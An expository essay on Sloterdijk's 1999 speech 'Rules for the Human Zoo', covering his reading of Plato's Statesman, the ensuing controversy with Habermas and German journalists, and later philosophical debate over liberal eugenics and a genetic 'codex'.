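*Wahl* can mean either "choice" or "election". Here it means choice, and *Unbehagen in der Macht der Wahl* (unease in the power of choice) plays on *Das Unbehagen in der Kultur*, the German title of Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*. Translating it as "vote" turns the sentence into a remark about disenchantment with democracy. The mistake is unfortunate because a few pages later Sloterdijk describes a Platonic ruler whose authority does not come from elections, and readers may well connect the two. "Willingly" reverses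 the mood of the passage, because people who were glad to become selectors would have no unease to overcome and no reason to plead innocence.

The two published translations render the end of the passage differently. Sloterdijk calls the questions *verschwommen und nicht geheuer*, blurred and rather sinister. Rorty's draft has "vague and risky", while Roney and Rossi (2021), who cite the 2017 translation, have "indistinct" and "frightening". The latter is closer, because *nicht geheuer* describes something that gives one the creeps. The horizon begins *sich zu lichten*, to clear, and a German audience at a Heidegger conference would have heard Heidegger's Clearing in the verb. Rorty's draft loses this allusion by translating the phrase as "begins to flicker".

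Roney and Rossi take breeding in the speech to mean the way technology enhances the human capacity for self-formation. This reading fits Sloterdijk's later books on practice and exercise better than the 1999 text, in which some people breed others. Sloterdijk turns next to Plato, who wrote about such an arrangement.

### Plato's herdsman

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor known as the Stranger and a young namesake of Socrates try to define the art of ruling. Sloterdijk describes their talk as both a working conversation among breeders and the founding charter of a European tradition that pictures politics as herding.

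The Stranger repeatedly divides a class in two and keeps one half. He treats ruling as a kind of herding, then divides herd animals into those that live in water and those that live on land, land animals into fliers and walkers, and walkers into horned and hornless. He divides the hornless animals into those that interbreed with other species, as horses do with donkeys, and those that don't, and divides the second group into four-footed and two-footed. The ruler therefore tends a herd of wingless, hornless bipeds. A later division separates tyranny, which is herding by force, from herding that the herd accepts. Sloterdijk enjoys the comedy of the exercise but warns that laughter can hide where it is going.

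Sloterdijk reads Plato's *Statesman* as leading to the question of whether the keepers of the human zoo differ from the kept in degree or in kind. If the difference is only one of degree, the herd could elect its shepherds and rotate them. But if they differ in kind, elections make no sense, only superior insight entitles anyone to rule, and a politician who campaigns as one of the people is a fraud. Sloterdijk credits Plato with identifying what every advanced civilization overlooks, that people are unequal in the knowledge that gives power.

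Plato's own answer to the question in the dialogue goes against the picture of a zoo. After the herding definition, the Stranger tells a myth about the age of Cronus, when a god steered the world and divine herdsmen looked after human beings, who sprang from the earth and had no families or cities. Then the god let go, the world reversed its motion, and people had to manage for themselves. The Stranger concludes that he and young Socrates made a serious mistake by defining a god from the previous age when they were looking for a mortal ruler in this one (274e–275c). Actual statesmen, he says, are much more like their subjects in nature and upbringing. He then replaces "rearing" in the definition with the broader "caring for", since kings don't feed their subjects.

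Sloterdijk saves the myth for the end of his account, where he uses it to say that the human shepherd is credible only as an earthly image of the divine one. Plato's Stranger, however, tells it to distinguish the two.

Plato is harsher about consent than Sloterdijk makes him. Sloterdijk accuses Popper of missing the word "voluntary", which does appear at 276e, but at 292–293 the Stranger abandons it as a test. He argues that someone who rules with true knowledge is a true ruler whether the subjects are willing or not, just as a doctor is still a doctor when he cuts and burns a patient who objects. Popper therefore had better grounds than Sloterdijk's footnote against him suggests.

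### The weaver and the two bonds

At the end of the dialogue, Plato replaces the image of the statesman as herdsman with that of a weaver, who joins brave and moderate characters as warp and weft. Plato thinks that brave people left to themselves drag a city into wars, and that moderate people are so fond of peace that they end up enslaved. Sloterdijk reads the weaving as another form of herding. He says the royal art rests on expert knowledge of breeding, and the statesman must remove unsuitable natures before he starts to weave. On this reading, Plato offers the programme of a humanist society in which a single complete humanist plans the qualities of an elite for the good of the whole.

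The "combing out" Sloterdijk describes is in Plato, where it is harsher than his verb suggests. Those who can't acquire courage and moderation and are driven to violence and injustice face death, exile or the loss of their rights, and the ignorant and abject become slaves (308e–309a). However, the ruler sorts people by how they respond to education, testing them as children at play and then handing them to teachers. The Stranger doesn't mention ancestry in this passage.

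The ruler joins those who remain with two bonds. The first, which the Stranger calls divine, consists of true and settled opinions about what is just and good, which education instils in the soul (309c). The second, human bond is marriage between brave and moderate families. The Stranger says these marriages are not hard to arrange once people share the right opinions (310a). In Plato, education therefore comes first and breeding follows from it, whereas Sloterdijk puts breeding at the centre and treats education as a cover for it.

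The breeding does come from Plato, though. The Stranger warns that courage which goes unmixed for many generations ends in madness, and that a modest soul bred only with its like grows sluggish and finally crippled (310d–e). The ruler is supposed to act on this theory of inheritance by mixing the two temperaments, which is the reverse of breeding for purity. The fifth book of the *Republic* would have given Sloterdijk a better example of a state that actually manages reproduction, since its rulers rig a marriage lottery so that the best people have the most children.

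He also passes over the passage in the *Statesman* that would have helped him most. At 301d–e, the Stranger says that cities do not produce kings who are visibly superior in body and soul from the start, as beehives do, so people have to come together and write down rules, following the traces of the best constitution as well as they can. This supports a codex drawn up by people who know they lack the expert's knowledge.

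### Letters that nobody collects

Sloterdijk ends the speech without returning to the codex. In Plato's myth, the gods withdrew and left human beings to look after themselves. The wise man then seemed the worthiest keeper, because he remembered best what the gods had seen. Without him as a model, the care of humans by humans remains a futile passion (Sartre had called man a useless passion). Two and a half thousand years after Plato, Sloterdijk says, the sages seem to have withdrawn as well, leaving people alone with their lack of wisdom and their half-knowledge.

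Their writings are still on the shelves, and people could read them if they knew why they should. Sloterdijk, who opened the speech by describing books as letters to friends, now compares these writings to uncollected mail from authors who may or may not still be friends. Letters that are no longer delivered, he says, become objects in an archive. In his account, archivists have succeeded the humanists. Occasionally one of them looks up an old text under a modern heading, and Sloterdijk imagines the pages beginning to flicker, as if in distant lightning. He wonders whether even the archive's cellar could become a Clearing. To the few who still look around there, he says, it must seem that our life is a confused answer to questions, and that we have forgotten where they were asked.

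## How the speech has been read and where the readings part

The *Frankfurter Rundschau* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on the Elmau speech in the summer of 1999, and readers wrote in to argue about whether it had scandalized the audience. On 2 September Thomas Assheuer, an editor at *Die Zeit*, attacked it in "Das Zarathustra-Projekt", and a few days later Reinhard Mohr followed in *Der Spiegel* with "Züchter des Übermenschen" ("breeder of the superman"). Sloterdijk answered in *Die Zeit* on 9 September with two open letters, a short one to Assheuer and a long one to Jürgen Habermas, the leading heir of the Frankfurt School and its tradition of critical social theory. He accused Habermas of sending pirated copies of the speech to journalists who had been Habermas's students, with instructions on how to misread it, and declared critical theory dead. Habermas denied having started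 the quarrel in a brief letter that *Die Zeit* printed on 16 September. But van Tuinen reports that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published a facsimile of a letter from Habermas to journalists that same day. Andrew Fisher wrongly reported in *Radical Philosophy* (2000) that Habermas published nothing on the affair. The excitement died down in October.

Thies thinks the quarrel was so heated partly because it was also about influence over Suhrkamp's academic list. He distinguishes three ways of reading the speech. A reader can try to unmask it, taking its sentences as symptoms of what Sloterdijk really wants, or can enjoy it as literature. A reader can also treat it as philosophy and ask whether Sloterdijk gets his predecessors right and whether his arguments work. Most of the journalists tried to unmask the speech, while Sloterdijk's defenders complained that nobody was reading him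 as a philosopher, so the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments.

### A eugenic programme

Assheuer thought Sloterdijk was calling for a working group of real philosophers and suitable geneticists, "unencumbered by democracy" (Graumann's translation in *Experts on philosophical reflection in public discourse*, 2000). Its members would stop debating moral questions and start revising the species by selection and breeding. Holzleithner adds that Assheuer saw this as a bargain in which philosophers would bless genetic research and regain their old rank above the sciences. Assheuer feared that artificial selection would deprive people of their freedom among equals.

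Mohr found traits of fascist rhetoric in the speech. Marques translates the summary above Mohr's article as accusing Sloterdijk of promoting prenatal selection and "optional" birth, so Holzleithner may have been wrong to attribute the word "optimal" to Mohr.

Habermas's letter contains more insult than argument. He wrote that Sloterdijk was thoughtlessly repeating the conservative anthropologist Arnold Gehlen's complaint that West German intellectuals moralized too much. He added that even the embittered old Gehlen would have hesitated to join in the fanfare about trembling, rotten bones, an allusion to a Nazi marching song. Thies thought this went too far. Habermas also seems to have used the phrase "genuinely fascist" in private. Thies takes it to refer to Sloterdijk and Marques takes it to refer to the speech, though Marques could not find the source document.

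Writers in English soon repeated the accusation as if it summarised the speech. Philosophy Now's *News* (1999) described the speech as a paper in praise of gene technology, which could enable "an elite community" to practise prenatal selection. The idea of such a community comes from Assheuer's article.

Long (2016), in *Transhuman Education*, offers a milder version. He thinks the speech appears to support positive eugenics, meaning improving the heritable traits of healthy people as well as preventing disease. He grants that Sloterdijk is equivocal about prenatal selection and could say he only wanted a debate. But he finds that answer disingenuous, because others at Elmau understood Sloterdijk to favour enhancement. That evidence is hearsay, and people disagree about what the audience understood. According to Marques, Sloterdijk said that the philosophers and theologians present had followed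 him well and that a few journalists had gone looking for a sensation. Long also relies on Rorty's translation, which uses the misleading phrase "optimal births".

### A diagnosis that asks for rules

Sloterdijk told Assheuer that he distinguished between legitimate medical optimization for individuals and illegitimate biopolitics for groups. He went further in *Animal Rights, Gene Technology, And Human Breeding*, a Logos interview from about 2001, where he calls the idea of breeding a superman "laughable", both morally and anthropologically, and says that deliberately producing complex traits will remain a fable for the foreseeable future. He accepts preventing the most severe hereditary diseases and calls it an expression of responsibility. "I don't believe in the God that created hare-lips," he says, objecting to people who give such conditions a religious meaning.

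Marques, who translated the speech into Portuguese, reads it as taking no position on what genetic techniques should be used for. He compares it with "What Should the Rules Be?", an article in *Time* in which the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan also called for a discussion of what to permit, but which caused no scandal.

Van Tuinen defends the speech more ambitiously. He thinks the critics mistook a meditation on what prescriptions are for a poor essay on moral rules. He even says that the plea for a codex "can only be understood as ironic", and cites a Dutch interview of 2000 in which Sloterdijk said that ontology and logic should come before ethics. The ironic reading is hard to believe, because van Tuinen himself writes, a page or so earlier, that such a codex is "dangerously lacking", and Marques reports that Sloterdijk kept telling interviewers that the techniques already existed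 and needed a codex to regulate them. The evidence favours the view that Sloterdijk was sincerely asking for rules but was reluctant to propose any.

### Little to say about genetics

Ernst Tugendhat thought that Sloterdijk had nothing to offer on the ethics of genetics, and showed what a contribution would look like. As Holzleithner reports, he set out four positions:

1. a ban on all genetic changes to living things;
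2. a ban on all genetic changes to human beings;
3. permission to alter only the genes responsible for hereditary disease;
4. permission to improve any bodily or mental trait.

Tugendhat expected most people to stop at the third. Anyone who went on to the fourth would have to say who decides what counts as an improvement, whether people could agree on criteria, and whether we have any right to treat our descendants as our artefacts. Sloterdijk addresses none of these questions. The sociologist Ulrich Beck, whom Thies quotes, called the speech at best a kind of bicycle bell on the intercontinental aircraft of human genetics.

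Writers on the left were unimpressed for another reason. Bogner (1999), in *Pflanzt euch höher*, accuses Sloterdijk of heading towards racial hygiene, but also says that moral philosophers such as Peter Singer and Richard Hare had already preached his distinction between individuals and groups. Bogner thinks nobody would have noticed if Sloterdijk had used a respectable bioethical term like "procreative autonomy". In the same issue of the weekly *Jungle World*, Tolmein (1999), in *Patentierte Trips und andere Manipulationen*, calls existing genetic engineering more modern than Sloterdijk and, above all, more dangerous.

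Holzleithner, writing in 2025, agrees that Sloterdijk started a discussion of breeding without offering any approach to the questions he raised, but also says that Sloterdijk demands that human beings become breeders of human beings. That demand would be an alarming answer to those questions.

Tugendhat's verdict is fair about genetics, but the speech has only a few sentences on that subject. Thies remarked in December 1999 that hardly anyone had yet examined Sloterdijk's idea of humanism or his assumptions about human nature, which take up most of the speech.

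### Whose views are these?

Thies notes that Sloterdijk doesn't clearly separate his own reflections from his accounts of other authors. This matters most for Assheuer's reading. The ruler with expert knowledge of breeding comes from Sloterdijk's retelling of Plato, and the pages on Plato don't mention geneticists. To arrive at the working group, Assheuer has to treat that ruler as Sloterdijk's own proposal and then add the geneticists himself. He also has to ignore the ending, where Sloterdijk says that the sages have withdrawn and left nobody qualified for the ruler's role.

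Marques's account of inhibition and disinhibition counts against the charge that Sloterdijk wanted Nietzsche's superman. Marques argues that breeding people to be great would require loosening at least some of the restraints that society puts on the strong. Sloterdijk wants more restraint, so he fits poorly in Nietzsche's party of large-scale breeders.

But his interest in taming raises a different suspicion, that he wanted genetics to do what schools no longer could. The best evidence is a footnote to the passage on genetic reform. In the note, Sloterdijk warns that schools may lose to television and violent films, as books once lost to the amphitheatre, unless a new "structure of cultivation" dampens the violence. Marques suspects Sloterdijk has some inhibiting form of genetic control in mind. Sloterdijk doesn't mention genes in the note, though, and Marques admits that his own further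 speculations about engineered temperaments go beyond anything Sloterdijk indicated.

The call to draw up a codex, however, is Sloterdijk's own, and anyone who treats the speech as pure diagnosis overlooks it.

### Would the codex limit selection or license it?

According to Holzleithner, Tugendhat feared that Sloterdijk's codex would serve as a licence for genetic practice. He thought Sloterdijk judged the codex in technical terms and expected ethics to come out of that practice, when ethics ought to govern it from the start. Sloterdijk's supporters can reply that a codex is by definition a set of rules, and that people who want no limits don't usually ask for one. Both sides are guessing what the codex would allow, because a codex can permit as well as forbid.

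Sloterdijk set a limit in his answer to Assheuer, but that came after the attack. In the speech he asks whether the whole species will be able to switch to prenatal selection. He could say that the switch would consist of millions of private decisions made without state direction. Even so, "medical optimization" may cover both curing disease and improving healthy people, and Tugendhat thought the boundary between those two was the critical one.

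Private decisions also have public effects. Graumann describes the worry about "private eugenics" that once testing is routine, parents who decline it come under pressure, and solidarity with disabled people and their families may weaken, although no single couple intends either result. Caplan similarly feared that the most likely abusers of genetic engineering were ordinary parents who didn't want their children to fall behind. A codex that banned group programmes but left individuals alone would therefore not address much of what critics of selection fear. In the interview, Sloterdijk concedes that rising standards could turn more and more traits into disabilities. He blames this on narcissistic people and asks how anyone could prohibit their perfectionism, which is a reasonable question but doesn't solve the problem.

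### One word for the school and the clinic

According to Graumann, Sloterdijk defended his broad use of "selection" by pointing out that rules of class, caste, marriage and education have always selected people. Marriage rules do influence which children are born, but including education raises the same difficulty as his argument from literacy.

Fisher describes how Tugendhat also distinguished the conventions every culture has about who has children with whom from the Nazis' selection by extermination. Tugendhat thought that anyone in Germany who uses one word for both has to explain how they are related, and Sloterdijk had not done so. He also denied that there are genes for morality. Moral norms differ between cultures and people have to learn them, so altering genes could not replace teaching them. Sloterdijk never says that there are such genes, and he could answer that a calm temperament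 may be partly heritable, although a calm person can still obey a cruel order.

Sloterdijk's "breeding" is broad enough to cover both schooling and clinical intervention in embryos consistently, but he equivocates when he moves from one to the other. People have always shaped each other through customs, but it doesn't follow that they should be less troubled about doing so through embryos, or that the same people should be in charge.

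### Who would write it

Sloterdijk never says who would write the codex. Marques points out that he also leaves open who the breeders are, which groups would impose the rules, and who would answer for the consequences. Assheuer assigned the task to an elite, and Bogner assumed it would fall to philosophers. In the codex passage, Sloterdijk mentions neither and writes only of people in general.

Sloterdijk is more forthcoming in the Logos interview. He says politicians must do what they can but can no longer act alone, and that decisions should come out of discussion and be subject to checks and balances. He leaves the hardest cases to parents, as "informed guardians". In his account, guardianship begins before birth, and protection increases as the embryo develops. By about the middle of pregnancy, he regards it as a human being whose rights nobody may deny. He also compares mothers to immigration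 officers, saying they have always decided which of the unborn to admit.

This is a recognizable liberal position with ordinary institutions, and it contradicts Assheuer's picture of an elite freed from democracy. But Sloterdijk stated it about two years late, and the speech's Platonic language had given readers little reason to expect it. He was also still somewhat evasive. When the interviewer asked whether he would join the chancellor's planned national ethics council, he said that depended on whether the interviewer or the chancellor was asking.

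### Habermas's argument of 2001

Thies points out that Habermas had already written three cautious articles on human cloning. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas gave the argument that his letter had lacked. He doesn't name Sloterdijk, but he mocks self-styled Nietzscheans who fantasize about a battle between small-scale and large-scale breeders, a clear reference to the speech.

Habermas mainly argues against liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose genetic improvements for their children as long as the state doesn't impose them. Its defenders often compare such choices to education. Habermas replies that a child can grow up to argue with her parents and reject what they taught her, but she cannot argue with a genetic programme. If her parents chose her genes to make her a musician, she keeps the genes they chose for that purpose even if she hates music, and she may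 no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life. The relationship is also permanently one-sided, because she can never choose her parents' genes. Habermas thinks that people in a liberal society can treat one another as equals only if none of them has designed another.

Slavoj Žižek had made a similar argument in September 1999. In Fisher's summary, Žižek held that a person who saw their body entirely as a product of choice would lose something that freedom depends on.

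There are good objections. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who did most to establish the term "liberal eugenics", argues that harmless improvements could give children more options, and so more autonomy. Allen Buchanan sees no categorical moral difference between traditional and genetic ways of improving children. Some schooling is irreversible too, since nobody can choose their first language again. Sloterdijk had his own reply in an earlier work, which van Tuinen quotes. He wrote that we expect people to be free although nobody asked them whether they wanted to exist, which implies that everyone begins life on terms others have set.

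Habermas can answer that a designed trait expresses someone's plan, whereas an accident of birth doesn't. Living with a talent is different from living with a talent that someone chose for you, even if the genes are the same. This argument doesn't prove that design destroys autonomy, and it assumes that people would experience their genes as instructions. But it gives a reason to treat genetic design differently from teaching, a distinction that Sloterdijk's vocabulary of breeding obscures. It also suggests a specific rule for a codex, that nobody should fix in another person what that person could never revise. Long thinks Habermas had Sloterdijk in mind when he criticized people who equate eugenics with education. He may have, but Agar, Buchanan and others had made the comparison much more explicitly.

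Habermas died on 14 March 2026 (Schweppenhäuser 2026, *Vom Café Marx über das Grand Hotel Abgrund zur Villa Massimo*). Holzleithner argued in 2025 that the dispute was still current because CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, had made genetic changes more feasible.

### From breeding to practice

Sloterdijk later changed his vocabulary. In "The Domestication of Being" (2001), he expands his natural history of the Clearing and argues that technology made human beings. Conty (2016), in *The Evil Berger in the Good Berger's Habit*, quotes him concluding elsewhere that people "do nothing perverse when they change themselves autotechnologically" (by their own techniques). This conclusion is more permissive than anything in the speech. It also doesn't follow from the history, since a technique that made us what we are could still be a bad one to use on a child.

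Sloterdijk adds a standard for judging techniques. Van Tuinen explains that Sloterdijk contrasts "allotechnology", which forces a material into a shape foreign to it, with "homeotechnology", which works with what the material is or can become by itself. Sloterdijk counts genetics, robotics and artificial intelligence among the fields moving towards homeotechnology. The contrast is attractive but hard to apply to an embryo, because an embryo could become many things and somebody still has to decide which to encourage.

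Conty objects that Sloterdijk's hope of replacing domination with cooperation ignores the Anthropocene, the proposed age in which human activity alters the whole planet. She argues that people have spread their breeding technologies everywhere, from the ozone layer to mosquitoes that resist insect repellent, and that the result looks more like an apocalypse than a partnership. Her criticism fits the later essays better than the speech, where Sloterdijk calls the evolutionary future sinister. He is also less indifferent to other species than she implies. In the Logos interview he condemns intensive livestock farming and wants lawyers to represent animals. But her mosquitoes illustrate his own idea of "breeding without breeder" well. Nobody planned them, so a codex that covered only deliberate selection would not have prevented them.

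The turn to exercise in *You Must Change Your Life* avoids a difficulty that Long found in the speech, where Sloterdijk seems to prefer people who breed themselves to people bred by others. Long asks how prenatal breeding could be self-breeding, since the parents choose and the child lives with the result. A violinist who practises scales is working on herself and can stop when she likes. An embryo cannot practise anything, so the later meaning of "anthropotechnics", though much more appealing, does not cover prenatal breeding, the hardest case for the 1999 codex.
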